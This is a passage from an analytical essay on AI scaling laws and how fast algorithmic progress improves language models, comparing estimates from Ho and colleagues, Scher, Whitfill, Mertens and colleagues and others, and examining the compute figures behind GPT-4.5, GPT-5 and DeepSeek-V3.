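with A and α different for each benchmark. For multiple-choice tests they first subtracted the score that a model would get by guessing. The formula produces an S-shaped curve. Suppose α is 0.3, so that ten times the compute halves −log Q, which is the same as taking the square root of Q. A model that starts at 6 per cent then goes to 25, 50, 71 and 84 per cent with successive tenfold rises. The gains in score grow at first and only later shrink, even while the gains in loss shrink all the way. A benchmark in the middle of its curve can therefore give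 the impression that progress is speeding up when nothing unusual is happening to the loss.

Krajewski and colleagues at Apple fitted this formula to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and predicted the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times more compute. The average error across twelve benchmarks was 2 percentage points, and the largest was 5.6 points, on school mathematics problems. These results conflict less with the 39 per cent than they seem to, because the team kept one recipe and one ratio of tokens to parameters for this test, and left out of the fit any run that scored less than 5 points above chance. They were predicting how a skill grows once it has appeared, which is easier than predicting when it will appear.

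How well loss predicts ability also depends on the training data. Lourie, Cho and colleagues rely on earlier evidence that models with the same loss have the same abilities if they learned from the same data, whatever their size or architecture. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* similarly found that benchmark scores followed a single curve in loss whether models were trained repeatedly on the same text or on paraphrases of it. But *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites work in which models with identical loss differed substantially on tests. Comparing losses can be misleading when the training data differs. Lourie, Hu and Cho show that the choice of text for measuring the loss can reverse which of two training datasets looks better.

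Benchmark scores also rise with compute across models from many developers, though this evidence does not come from a controlled experiment. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) collected results for about 7,000 versions of openly available models on six benchmarks. For each level of pre-training compute, they estimated a "capability boundary", the score that 98 per cent of models do not exceed. The boundary followed an S-shaped curve in the logarithm of compute. At 10²⁴ FLOP, it was 83 per cent on an instruction-following test and 54 per cent on hard mathematics problems.

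They then fitted the boundary to models from one period and checked it against the next. On four benchmarks, mostly tests of knowledge and reasoning, it barely moved, which would suggest that later models had gained little except through pre-training compute. In mathematics it kept rising, so developers were getting better results from the same pre-training compute. The stable results deserve some caution because the test covered models only up to March 2025 and most of its periods lasted only three months. A flat line that ignored compute missed the intended 98 per cent by 3.6 points on average, compared with 2.2 for the fitted curve, so even a poor formula can do fairly well on this check. The rise in mathematics may not come from better methods alone, because Zhang and colleagues counted only pre-training compute and developers have invested heavily in reinforcement learning for mathematics.

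### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning, which developers mostly apply to problems with checkable answers, has its own scaling curves. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), Khatri, Madaan and colleagues carried out the first large systematic study of how its results improve with compute. Their experiments used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, including 100,000 on a single run, and most used a model with 8 billion parameters. They measured the share of correct answers on mathematics problems held out from training.

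A share cannot exceed 100 per cent, so they fitted an S-shaped curve instead of a power law:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the score before reinforcement learning and A is the ceiling that the score approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. For example, two hypothetical recipes might both start at 20 per cent with B equal to 1. The quick one has a ceiling of 60 per cent and gets halfway there after 1 unit of compute, while the slow one has a ceiling of 70 per cent and gets halfway after 10 units. After 1 unit, the quick recipe scores 40 per cent and the slow one about 25 per cent. After 100 units, the quick recipe scores about 60 per cent and the slow one about 65 per cent. A researcher who compared them only in small runs would therefore choose the recipe that does worse with more compute.

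Real recipes differed both in their ceiling and in how fast the model approached it. Higher numerical precision in the network's last layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, and the loss function and batch size also affected it. Allowing longer answers slowed early gains but raised the ceiling. Other choices, such as the order of the problems and the method of averaging and normalising rewards, mostly changed the speed. With a stable recipe, the early part of a long run predicted the rest well.

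Near the ceiling, a developer who keeps the same recipe and model gains almost nothing from using more compute for reinforcement learning, and must change one of them to improve results much further. However, the held-out problems resembled the training problems, so the ceiling applies to one kind of mathematics problem and may not apply to the model's abilities in general.

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argued in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025) that improving a model through reinforcement learning takes a lot of compute. He compared two charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. Both showed scores on a mathematics competition, one against the compute used for reinforcement learning and the other against the compute used while answering. Scores rose in a straight line against the logarithm of compute in both charts, but the line for reinforcement learning was about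 half as steep. Raising the score from roughly 20 to 80 per cent would take about 100 times more compute while answering, or about 10,000 times more for reinforcement learning. Ord thinks developers could make the early increases in reinforcement learning only because they started from a tiny base, and that they can't keep making them once it uses as much compute as pre-training.

Even if Ord reads the charts correctly, there are reasons to doubt his forecast. It rests on one model family and one competition, and OpenAI printed no units on the compute axes. The slope also comes from a 2024 training recipe, and Khatri and colleagues show that changing a recipe can alter both how fast performance improves with compute and where it levels off. Training compute and test-time compute are also hard to separate, because reinforcement learning trains a model to make use of a long answer, which Ord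 himself regards as a large part of its benefit. If so, some of the gain from training compute appears only when the model can use a lot of compute at test time.

### Test-time compute

The effect of test-time compute is unusually easy to isolate, because researchers can keep the same trained model and change only how much it may write. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) did this in 2026 with several leading models on seven benchmarks. According to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do*, success rates on software engineering tasks rose by about 25 per cent when the limit was raised from 1 million to 10 million tokens. About 8 per cent of the cybersecurity tasks required at least 10 million tokens, and some needed 50 million. But on a medical benchmark, every model stopped improving within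 the standard budget. AISI's explanation is that extra tokens help most when a model can check its own work, for instance by running a program it has written.

An AI agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a human expert a minute, millions on an hour-long task, and billions on a week-long task. These figures are only orders of magnitude, but they imply that token use rises faster than task length, roughly as task length to the power of 1.7 to 1.9. The same pattern appears in AISI's estimates of the time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that a model can complete with a given reliability. Giving one recent model twenty times the compute (50 million tokens instead of 2.5 million) extended its horizon about sixfold, from about 40 minutes to about four hours.

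Newer models gained more from the larger token budgets than older ones did, so estimates of progress are faster at those budgets. With 50 million tokens, the time horizon of successive leading models on cybersecurity tasks doubled every 40 to 50 days, compared with every 67 to 91 days on the smaller budget. The extra tokens explain why a given model does better at the higher limit, but not why newer models make better use of them. That improvement came from training, and AISI's experiment does not show whether it was due to more training compute or a better method.

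In *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (2026), James Tillman asks whether a model can benefit from more compute on a task than it ever used on one during training. Suppose a model never wrote more than 100,000 tokens on a problem during reinforcement learning. Longer answers might stop helping at about 100,000 tokens, as Tillman thinks was true of o1 and DeepSeek's R1. Or the model might keep improving at a million tokens or more, which he calls compute extrapolation. He believes developers began to master this only in the past year, and perhaps only in some fields.

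A few unusually long training problems could make the boundary unclear, so Tillman sets it at the point below which 99 per cent of training compute was spent. He describes extrapolation with two numbers, the ceiling and the slope. The ceiling is the multiple of that boundary at which the score stops rising. The slope is the gain beyond the boundary divided by the gain expected from the earlier curve. If a model scores 50 at the boundary and 60 at ten times the compute, where the earlier curve points to 70, the slope is 0.5.

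If gains stop at the boundary, the benefits of test-time compute depend on training compute, because developers must train a model on longer attempts before it can make use of more time. If gains continue past the boundary, which is compute extrapolation, anyone with enough money can get more out of a finished model. Outsiders can rarely tell which case applies because developers do not publish how much compute they used per task in training. AISI's curves show scores rising up to tens of millions of tokens, but we don't know where the boundary lies for any of the models it tested.

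### One curve for each method

Each of these curves describes a single method, so following one curve can't show the effect of a better method. According to Epoch AI, a better method shifts the whole curve or, if the innovation is scale-dependent, changes its slope.

Suppose a developer's loss falls from 2.55 to 2.31 over a few years. In the worked example, ten times the compute would achieve this with no change in methods. The developer could also have reached the same loss by keeping the old budget and adopting methods with a compute-equivalent gain of 10, or by combining about three times the compute with methods about three times as efficient. The scaling law shows that compute alone would have been enough, at least within the range researchers have tested. To find out how developers actually reduced their losses, researchers have to compare models from different years, which used different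 methods.

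## Statistical estimates of how fast algorithms improve

Retraining old designs at modern scale is expensive, so most researchers who compare models from different years use records of released models. For each model they need a release date, an estimate of training compute and a measure of capability. Some pick a score and track the least compute anyone has used to reach it. Others fit a scaling law with an added term for the date, and calculate the rate of algorithmic progress from that term. Either way, the estimate includes gains from better training data as well as better algorithms.

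### The compute needed for a fixed score

Hernandez and Brown set the threshold at AlexNet's image-classification accuracy. They re-implemented 15 popular open-source networks and found that the compute needed to reach that accuracy fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. The compute needed halved about every 16 months, or fell by a factor of about 1.7 a year.

The measured rate of improvement depends on the accuracy threshold used. Suppose an old network's accuracy levels off near 60 per cent however long it trains, and a new one's near 80 per cent. To reach 50 per cent, the old network might need twice as much compute as the new one. To reach 59 per cent, it might need a thousand times as much, and no amount would get it to 61 per cent. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate, in Epoch AI's summary of their computer vision study, that switching from an easy threshold to a difficult one can change the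 measured rate by about a factor of ten.

### A scaling law with a date in it

Erdil and Besiroglu fitted one formula to about a hundred image classifiers, which avoided the need to choose a threshold. They estimated that better algorithms were worth a doubling of compute every nine months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 4 to 25 months. That is 2.5× a year, with a range of 1.4× to 8×, and Hernandez and Brown's lower figure falls within that range. Using Shapley values, they attributed about 45 per cent of the improvement to compute, 45 per cent to algorithms and 10 per cent to larger datasets.

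Ho and colleagues applied the same approach to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They started from the Chinchilla formula and let its terms for parameters N and training tokens D shrink with time as well as with scale:

L = (A/N^α) × e^(−at) + (B/D^β) × e^(−bt)

Here t is the number of years since a reference date, and a and b set how quickly methods improve. The formula leaves out the loss floor because the data did not allow a good estimate of it. One year of progress multiplies the second term by e^(−b). Training on e^(b/β) times as much text would have the same effect, so effective data grows at a rate of b/β a year. Effective parameters grow at a rate of a/α, and effective compute grows at the sum of the two rates. For example, if effective parameters doubled every 24 months and effective data every 12 months, effective compute would double every 8 months.

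Ho and colleagues' central estimate was that the compute needed for a given performance halves every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This is an improvement of 2.7× a year, usually rounded to 3×, with an interval of 1.8× to 6.3×. The interval depends on the analysis. Pooling the ten best of about 90 versions of the formula gave 7.8 months, with an interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months. The published conference version gives a 90 per cent interval of about 2 to 22 months, or roughly 1.5× to 64× a year.

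Extrapolated from 2014 to 2023, their estimate implies that better methods increased effective compute 22,000-fold. Training compute itself grew about a million-fold over the same period, so it would account for 58 per cent of the growth in effective compute on a logarithmic scale. They also used Shapley values to divide up the improvement in performance between pairs of models, and attributed 60 to 95 per cent of it to compute, depending on the pair. Between a 2012 recurrent network and GPT-3, for example, about 81 per cent of the gain came from larger models and more text, and 19 per cent from using them more efficiently.

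Ho and colleagues warn against taking the 22,000-fold figure literally. They saw no gain as large as 10,000-fold in their data, and the formula assumes that a new method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. They also estimated that the Transformer alone gave a compute-equivalent gain of 7.2, or nearly two years of algorithmic progress. The interval ran from 3.3 to 45.7, so data like these are a poor way to estimate the value of a single invention.

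### Newer models and faster estimates

Language models now outgrow many benchmarks within a year or two, which makes it hard to follow progress on any one test. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined results for 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They gave each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty, and assumed that the score follows an S-shaped curve in the difference between the two. Then they related a model's capability M to its training compute F:

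M = k × ln F + b

In this equation, k measures how much capability improves with compute when the training recipe stays the same, and b measures the quality of the recipe. They estimated k from three generations of Llama, Meta's openly available models, because the four models in each generation shared a recipe, and got an average of 0.168. They used this to work out b for the other models and found that it rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable ones. To gain 0.297 units of capability from compute alone, a developer would have to raise ln F by 0.297/0.168, or about 1.77, which takes roughly 6 times as much compute. Their main estimate of algorithmic progress is therefore 6× a year.

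This figure depends heavily on k, which was estimated from just twelve models. The rate is 4× a year with the k from Llama 2 and 20× with the k from Llama 3.1. Estimating k from all the models at once gives only 2.7×, but Ho, Denain and colleagues expect this to be too low. Newer models have both more compute and better recipes, so comparing across all of them overstates the effect of compute. A simple regression on compute and date gave 20×. They also tracked the least compute needed to reach each of ten narrow bands of capability, which gave a median of 10× and a range of 2× to 400×.

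Aaron Scher used this last approach in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, studies the risks of advanced AI.) He combined Epoch AI's compute estimates for models from 2023 to 2025 with an index that averages ten benchmarks. For each of several scores, he drew a line through the models that had reached it with less compute than any earlier model. The median slope was 16× a year, and an average weighted by his own judgement was 57×. The slopes varied widely, from about 9× a year at a score of 20 to 210× at 25 and 30,000× at 45.

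The steepest line starts with Grok 3, an xAI model that used an unusually large amount of compute. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level about a week later with much less. Scher points out that algorithms did not improve tenfold during that week.

Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, who co-wrote *A Rosetta Stone*, objected in the comments that such a wide spread shows that the method is unreliable. He also suspected that Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1 model were responsible for the result. When Scher removed both, the weighted average fell from 57× to 44× and the median stayed at 16×, and Shah withdrew that part of his criticism. He agreed that 3× is too low an estimate of how fast later developers catch up with an old score. He still thinks Scher's figures are too high, partly because reasoning models replace some training compute with test-time compute.

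Two models from the Chinese company Alibaba illustrate both sides of this argument. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and scored higher with about a tenth of the training compute, equivalent to a reduction of about 40× a year. But the newer model's answers use so many more tokens that it costs more to run.

Scher counts distilled models because anyone trying to catch up can use them. His estimate is therefore relevant to how quickly a known capability spreads, but it probably exaggerates how much the best models are improving because of better methods.

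### Prices, and a range of guesses

In *The Price of Progress* (2025), Gundlach and another group of colleagues used prices to estimate algorithmic progress. In a passage that Scher quotes, they report that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell by 5× to 10× a year. Competition can lower prices without any technical change, so they looked separately at open models. They also divided by the fall in hardware costs, about 1.3× a year, which left an algorithmic improvement of about 3× a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) sets its baseline rate from several estimates, including one of their figures, 3.22× for graduate-level science questions.

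*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists this result alongside the 8-month halving time of Ho and colleagues and a guess of about 4× a year by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. The numbers are close, but this is weak confirmation because prices measure the cost of running a trained model, while Ho and colleagues measured the compute needed to train one. The two Qwen models show that running cost and training compute can move in opposite directions.

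Anson Ho, the first author of both studies by Ho and colleagues, reviewed the evidence for Epoch AI in February 2026. The estimates he found for pre-training ranged from about 1.1× to 300× a year, including their error bars. His own best guess, after accounting for all training compute, is 10× a year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2× to 50×.

| Source | Central estimate per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
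| Hernandez and Brown (vision) | 1.7× | none given |
| Erdil and Besiroglu (vision) | 2.5× | 1.4–8× (95% interval) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 2.7× | 1.8–6.3× (95% interval) |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025, as listed by Epoch AI | 3× | 2–40× (95% interval) |
| *The Price of Progress* (cost of running a model) | 3× | varies with the score |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues, main method | 6× | 1–50× (across Llama generations) |
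| The same, least compute for a fixed capability | 10× | 2–400× (across bands) |
| The same, regression on compute and date | 20× | 7–40× (95% interval) |
| Scher, overall judgement on catching up | 20× | 2–200× (80% interval) |
| Anson Ho, overall judgement | 10× | 2–50× (80% interval) |

Two other publications from 2026 quote ranges that mostly come from these studies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives 2× to 6× a year, citing a 2024 study, which is almost the same as the original interval of Ho and colleagues. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain advanced AI, gives 3× to 60×, citing Ho and colleagues, Ho's review and Scher. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) implies a lower figure. It found that progress shared across developers raised efficiency by only 7.5× in total, while compute at the frontier grew nearly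 5,000-fold. If compute in its sample grew at the usual 5× a year, efficiency rose about 1.5× a year, excluding gains from methods that individual developers keep to themselves.

### GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b

Ho's review compares two OpenAI models trained with about the same amount of compute. Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP by the 6ND rule. gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, is much smaller but does substantially better on the exam questions in MMLU.

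To turn the higher score into a rate of progress, we need to know how much compute the older methods would have needed to reach it. Epoch AI estimated this from the relationship between pre-training compute and MMLU scores among OpenAI's non-reasoning models, and got a rate of 2× to 5× a year. Over five years, these rates compound to a gain of between 32-fold and about 3,000-fold, so the total is uncertain by a factor of about 100 even though the two models being compared came from one developer and used similar compute.

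The comparison is good evidence that something other than training compute improved a great deal. It doesn't isolate the effect of algorithms, because the training text also changed and gpt-oss-20b can reason at length before it answers. gpt-oss-20b may also be a distilled model, in which case the total omits the compute used to train the stronger model it learned from.

### What the rates imply for compute's share

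The accounting claim, that compute explains the larger part of the gains, depends directly on these rates. If training compute grows 5× a year and efficiency grows g× a year, effective compute grows 5g× a year, and compute's share of that growth on a logarithmic scale is

ln 5 / (ln 5 + ln g)

| Algorithmic progress per year | Growth of effective compute | Compute's share |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | 10× | 70% |
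| 3× | 15× | 59% |
| 5× | 25× | 50% |
| 10× | 50× | 41% |
| 50× | 250× | 29% |

Compute contributes more than algorithms if algorithmic progress is slower than 5× a year, and less if it is faster. Ho's judgement, an interval of 2× to 50×, is too wide to show which contributes more. The choice of method within a single study can also reverse the answer. With the rates Ho, Denain and colleagues calculated, compute's share is 62 per cent if k comes from all models together, 47 per cent in their main estimate and 35 per cent with the k from Llama 3.1.

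We should be careful about which rates we put into this formula. Scher's 57× would give compute a share of only 28 per cent, but he measured how quickly developers catch up with old scores, and the formula is meant for growth at the frontier. Ho himself finds the 10× guess "fishy", because ten times a year over the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 implies a million-fold gain, and the two models are not that different in design. He suspects that better data and scale-dependent innovations account for much of the gain. If so, most of the 59 per cent that the table leaves for "algorithms" does not come from a steady flow of new algorithms.

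### Whitfill's criticism

Ho and colleagues assumed in 2024 that efficiency depends only on the date, so that every developer in a given year has equally good methods. Ho accepts that this is untrue. Parker Whitfill's *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025) shows how the assumption can distort the estimated rate. Developers learn how good their methods are, for instance from small experiments, before deciding how much compute to use, so compute and the quality of methods may be correlated among developers in the same year. Ho's formula cannot represent this correlation.

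Suppose compute grows 5× a year and efficiency 3×, so that effective compute grows 15×. Suppose also that in any given year, a large developer uses ten times as much compute as a small one. If the large developer's methods are also twice as efficient, it has 20 times the effective compute. A statistician who sees only the tenfold difference in compute will attribute the whole advantage to compute and overestimate its effect. The 15-fold yearly growth in effective compute will then look like the effect of an 8-fold increase in compute. Since compute actually grew 5×, the statistician will attribute only the remaining 1.6× to algorithmic progress, about half the true rate.

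Now suppose the large developer's methods are half as efficient, and perhaps it used more compute to compensate. Its tenfold advantage in compute is then worth only a factor of five, so the estimate understates the effect of compute. The 15-fold growth appears to require a 48-fold increase in compute, which leaves a factor of 9.6 attributed to algorithms.

So the estimate is too low if developers with better methods use more compute, and too high if they use less. Whitfill thinks either is plausible. The companies with the largest datasets often have the most skilled engineers, but a company with better methods may be able to stay ahead without scaling up as much. He simulated a true rate of progress of 45 per cent a year, using the real dates and dataset sizes from Ho and colleagues' data. The estimated rate was 16.5 per cent when the correlation between dataset size and the quality of methods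 was 0.5, and 93 per cent when it was −0.5. He cautions that the exact numbers depend on how much he assumed developers differ.

To judge the direction of the bias, he compared estimates of β, the exponent on training data. It is about 0.37 in controlled experiments, where methods stay the same, but Ho and colleagues estimated about 0.04, which suggests that their formula underestimates the effect of data. The rate of progress is b/β, so if β is nine times too small, the growth rate is nine times too large. Correcting this would reduce 2.7× a year to about 1.1× and raise compute's share to about 94 per cent.

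Whitfill calls this a first-pass estimate, and there is good reason to doubt its size. The experimental exponent comes from a formula with a loss floor, while Ho and colleagues left the floor out, and exponents are smaller without one. Kaplan and colleagues, who also used no floor, experimentally found an exponent of 0.095 for training data. By the same rough reasoning, that exponent would make the growth rate about 2.4 times too large instead of nine times, and reduce 2.7× a year to about 1.5×. Ho and colleagues attribute their low exponent to the scale of the models in their data. Ho nevertheless describes the criticism as "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" in his review.

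In later work on Llama models, Ho, Denain and colleagues partly avoided this problem by measuring the effect of compute among models with the same recipe. But this left them only twelve models from which to estimate k, and such a small sample is another source of error.

### Missing compute, post-training and benchmarks

Developers often keep their training compute secret, and outsiders' estimates can be far off. These errors matter most when a researcher looks for the least compute that has reached a given score, because a model with underestimated compute will appear to set a record. Scher's early estimates were about 200× a year, before he corrected the compute figures for a few models. Short intervals between releases can also produce absurd estimates. GPT-5 came out a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. If that counted as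 a month of algorithmic progress, the yearly rate would be 5¹², or more than 200 million×.

The estimates also account poorly for post-training. Ho and colleagues excluded it in 2024, and later studies include some of its benefits but little of its compute, because developers publish so little about it. Leaving out the benefits makes progress look too slow, while leaving out the compute makes newer models look too efficient. Scher believes that post-training used less than a tenth as much compute as pre-training in most of the models he studied, though he names Grok 4 as an exception. According to Epoch AI, early reasoning models improved about as much on some science and mathematics tests as they would have with ten times the compute, a gain that an estimate based on pre-training alone would miss.

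Developers may also tune their models to well-known benchmarks. Ho thinks this is a reason to be only slightly more sceptical of fast estimates, because some of the improvement carries over to other tasks. Ho, Denain and colleagues looked for such tuning by comparing models' results on benchmarks that leading developers report with their results on benchmarks those developers don't report. Models appeared 0.12 units more capable on the reported ones, compared with progress of 0.55 units a year at the frontier. Random divisions of the benchmarks often produced differences as large, so the result was not statistically significant. But the comparison included only 19 benchmarks, so it could easily have missed a moderate amount of tuning.

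Ho's main reply to these doubts is that different methods keep showing that algorithms improve severalfold a year, which he thinks is unlikely to be a coincidence. The agreement would be more convincing if the methods used separate data, but Ho's studies and Scher's rely on Epoch AI's records of released models. Whitfill's criticism applies to nearly any estimate based on such records.

Whitfill recommends experiments in which researchers choose the compute and the algorithms themselves. Computer scientists have done something similar for SAT solvers, programs that check whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. In a study that Ho and colleagues describe, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) ran solvers from 2019 on computers from 1999, and solvers from the early 2000s on computers from 2019. The two combinations solved a similar number of problems, so better algorithms had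 helped about as much as better hardware over those twenty years.

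## Comparisons between developers and between models

Matthias Mertens, Natalia Fischl-Lanzoni and Neil Thompson of MIT avoided the assumption that Whitfill criticised. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, published in February 2026, they let the quality of methods differ from one developer to another. They wanted to know whether leading developers owe their position to proprietary techniques, the "secret sauce" of the title, or to having more compute. They collected scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam questions, for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, and fitted one equation to all of them:

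ln(y/(1 − y)) = β₀ + β log₁₀C + δ + ν + ε

Here y is the share of questions a model answers correctly, corrected for guessing. The left side is the log-odds of a correct answer, which turns an S-shaped curve into a straight line. On the right, β₀ is a constant, C is training compute calculated with the 6ND rule, and β is the rise in log-odds from each tenfold increase in compute.

The other three terms represent kinds of efficiency. δ depends only on which of three periods a model came out in, so it represents progress that all developers share. ν has one value for each major developer and represents its "secret sauce", which can include private data and stronger "teacher" models as well as techniques. ε is the remaining efficiency specific to each model.

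Mertens and colleagues estimated β at 0.789. Ten times the compute therefore multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 2.2, which raises a 30 per cent chance to 49 per cent, or an 80 per cent chance to 90 per cent. Dividing δ by β converts shared progress into compute. For the last period δ is 0.692, and 10^(0.692/0.789) is 7.5, so a model from the first period needed 7.5 times as much compute to get the same score as one from the last.

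### Why compute explains 88 per cent or 32 per cent

Mertens and colleagues calculate that compute accounts for 77 per cent of the score of Meta's Llama 2 70B, the best model in the first period, and 88 per cent of the score of GPT-4.5, the best in the last. Yet compute explains only 32 per cent of the variation in scores across all 809 models. The smallest amount of compute that a major developer used to reach a score of 15 per cent fell 50-fold, or 8,000-fold if small developers are included.

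The 32 per cent is low partly because of which models are in the sample. Most come from the Hugging Face Open LLM Leaderboard, where anyone could submit a modified version of an open model, and 770 of the entries descend from 211 base models. If a hundred people each fine-tune the same base model, their versions all have nearly the same training compute, so compute explains almost none of the variation among them, even though none would work without it. In the full sample, 47 per cent of the variation is specific to individual models and is not explained by compute, period or developer. When Mertens and colleagues looked only at major developers, compute's share rose to 45 per cent.

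The 50-fold fall is in the compute needed to reach a score that an earlier model had already achieved. It compares a Google model trained with 10²³·¹ FLOP to a newer Nvidia model trained with 10²¹·⁴. By the equation, using that much less compute should have lowered the newer model's score by 1.4 in log-odds. Shared progress offset about 0.7 of this and Nvidia's own advantages about 0.8, so the newer model scored slightly higher. A developer that wants the best score can use the same improvements and much more compute. Compute can therefore matter most at the frontier even while the amount needed to reach an old score falls sharply.

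### Testing the estimates

The 77 and 88 per cent figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because they depend on where we start counting compute. Each is a share of a level on a logarithmic scale, which has no natural zero. The published coefficients reproduce both figures if we start at about 10¹⁸ FLOP, a starting point the paper does not state. If we start at 10²², the shares fall to 52 and 81 per cent.

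Changes between two models don't have this problem, because the starting point cancels out. From Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5, the log-odds rose by 2.5. Mertens and colleagues attribute +2.9 to compute, +0.7 to shared progress, +0.3 to the difference between the two developers and −1.3 to the individual models. Compute would explain more than the entire gain. But the −1.3 means that GPT-4.5's efficiency relative to OpenAI's other models was 40 to 50 times lower than Llama 2 70B's relative to Meta's other models. A difference that large suggests an error in the compute figures.

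The estimate of shared progress is also uncertain. The midpoints of the first and last periods are about 19 months apart, so 7.5× corresponds to roughly 3.5× a year. (Assuming that compute in the sample grew at the usual 5× a year gives a rate of 1.5× a year, which is too low because it implies that the midpoints are more than five years apart.) However, δ was 0.702 in the middle period and 0.692 in the last, so the equation implies that shared methods stopped improving around the start of 2024, which is implausible. The estimate also depends on the sample. Shared progress is about 2× with the coefficients for major developers only, and about 50× with those for the larger half of their models.

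The estimates of secret sauce are least certain for the companies that people most want to know about. OpenAI's models appear about ten times as efficient as those of small developers, but the standard error is nearly as large as the estimate. The same is true of Anthropic and xAI.

Whitfill's criticism still applies in part. The developer term captures only advantages that stay constant throughout the sample. If a company hires more researchers and buys more data as its training runs grow, the estimated effect of compute will include those benefits. Random errors in the compute figures flatten the slope, which makes the estimate too low.

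The sample also ends just as reasoning models were spreading. Mertens and colleagues left out ten of these models, including o1, because they had no data on test-time compute. When they added the models back, scale accounted for less of the progress at the frontier but remained the largest factor.

### The 5,000-fold rise in compute

The rise of nearly 5,000-fold in frontier compute depends on the figures for two models. The figure for Llama 2 70B is sound, because Meta trained 70 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens, which comes to 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP. For GPT-4.5, the researchers use 10²⁷·⁶, or about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. They took the sizes of closed models from estimates on the website LifeArchitect.ai, which they acknowledge are very uncertain. The site's *Models Table* lists GPT-4.5 at 4.5 trillion parameters. At that size, 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP implies about 150 trillion training tokens, ten times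 as many as the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model.

Other estimates of GPT-4.5's training compute are far lower. Epoch AI puts it at 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The Interconnects newsletter post *GPT-4.5* cites estimates of about ten times GPT-4's compute, or roughly 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The largest run in Epoch's list, xAI's Grok 3, used 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about a ninth of what Mertens and colleagues assume for GPT-4.5. The table shows what each figure would mean for the rise of 2.5 in log-odds if β stayed the same.

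| Compute for GPT-4.5 (FLOP) | Increase over Llama 2 70B | Log-odds from compute | Share of the rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 10²⁷ (Mertens and colleagues) | 5,000× | 2.9 | 115% |
| 2 × 10²⁶ (ten times GPT-4) | 250× | 1.9 | 74% |
| 6.4 × 10²⁵ (Epoch AI) | 76× | 1.5 | 58% |

Compute is still the largest contributor in every row. But we can't rely much on the last row, because Epoch AI appears to have inferred GPT-4.5's compute from its benchmark scores, which almost guarantees that the model lies near the usual trend.

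The sample also exaggerates how fast the frontier moved, because it starts with Llama 2 70B, which was then the best model in the sample but not the best in the world. OpenAI had released GPT-4 four months earlier, in March 2023, and GPT-4 used about 25 times as much compute by Epoch AI's estimate. From GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, training compute grew only 3-fold by Epoch AI's figures, or 10-fold by the estimates Interconnects cites.

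Mertens and colleagues checked whether their result holds without the LifeArchitect.ai estimates. The best model in the last period is then DeepSeek-V3, and they again find that compute contributed most. But this check also contains an error, because its figure for DeepSeek-V3's training compute is about 18 times too high. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, in which the network contains many alternative blocks, called experts, and a small router chooses a few of them for each token. The other experts are not used for that token, so the N in 6ND should be the number of active parameters. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, but only 37 billion are active, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. That gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Mertens and colleagues use 10²⁵·⁸, which is what the rule gives for all 671 billion parameters.

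With the lower figure, DeepSeek-V3 used four times the compute of Llama 2 70B. At the same β, this adds about 0.5 in log-odds, while the two models' scores imply a total rise of about 1.8, so compute explains roughly a quarter of the rise. (The paper's table gives a total of 2.5, which does not match the scores.) A quarter is only a rough figure, because correcting every mixture-of-experts model in the sample would also change β. DeepSeek-V3 was also unusually efficient, so data on less efficient leading models would probably show a larger role for compute. Still, nobody outside the companies has compute figures good enough to support the claim that 80 to 90 per cent of frontier performance comes from scale.

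### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

Because the compute data are so poor, single cases can be nearly as informative as a regression, particularly when one developer made both models. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 in August. Each whole-numbered GPT generation had used about 100 times the training compute of the one before. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but outperformed it on many useful tasks, such as coding and search.

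One possible explanation is that pre-training had stopped working. The blogger tmychow tested this in *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, using the eight text-only Llama 3 models, which Meta released within eight months and presumably built with much the same methods. He fitted a curve to their scores against pre-training compute and extrapolated it to a model with ten times GPT-4's compute. GPT-4.5 scored on or above the curve. This is some evidence that scaling still worked, but GPT-4.5 came out two years after GPT-4, and if methods improved threefold each year, it should have scored well above a curve that holds methods constant.

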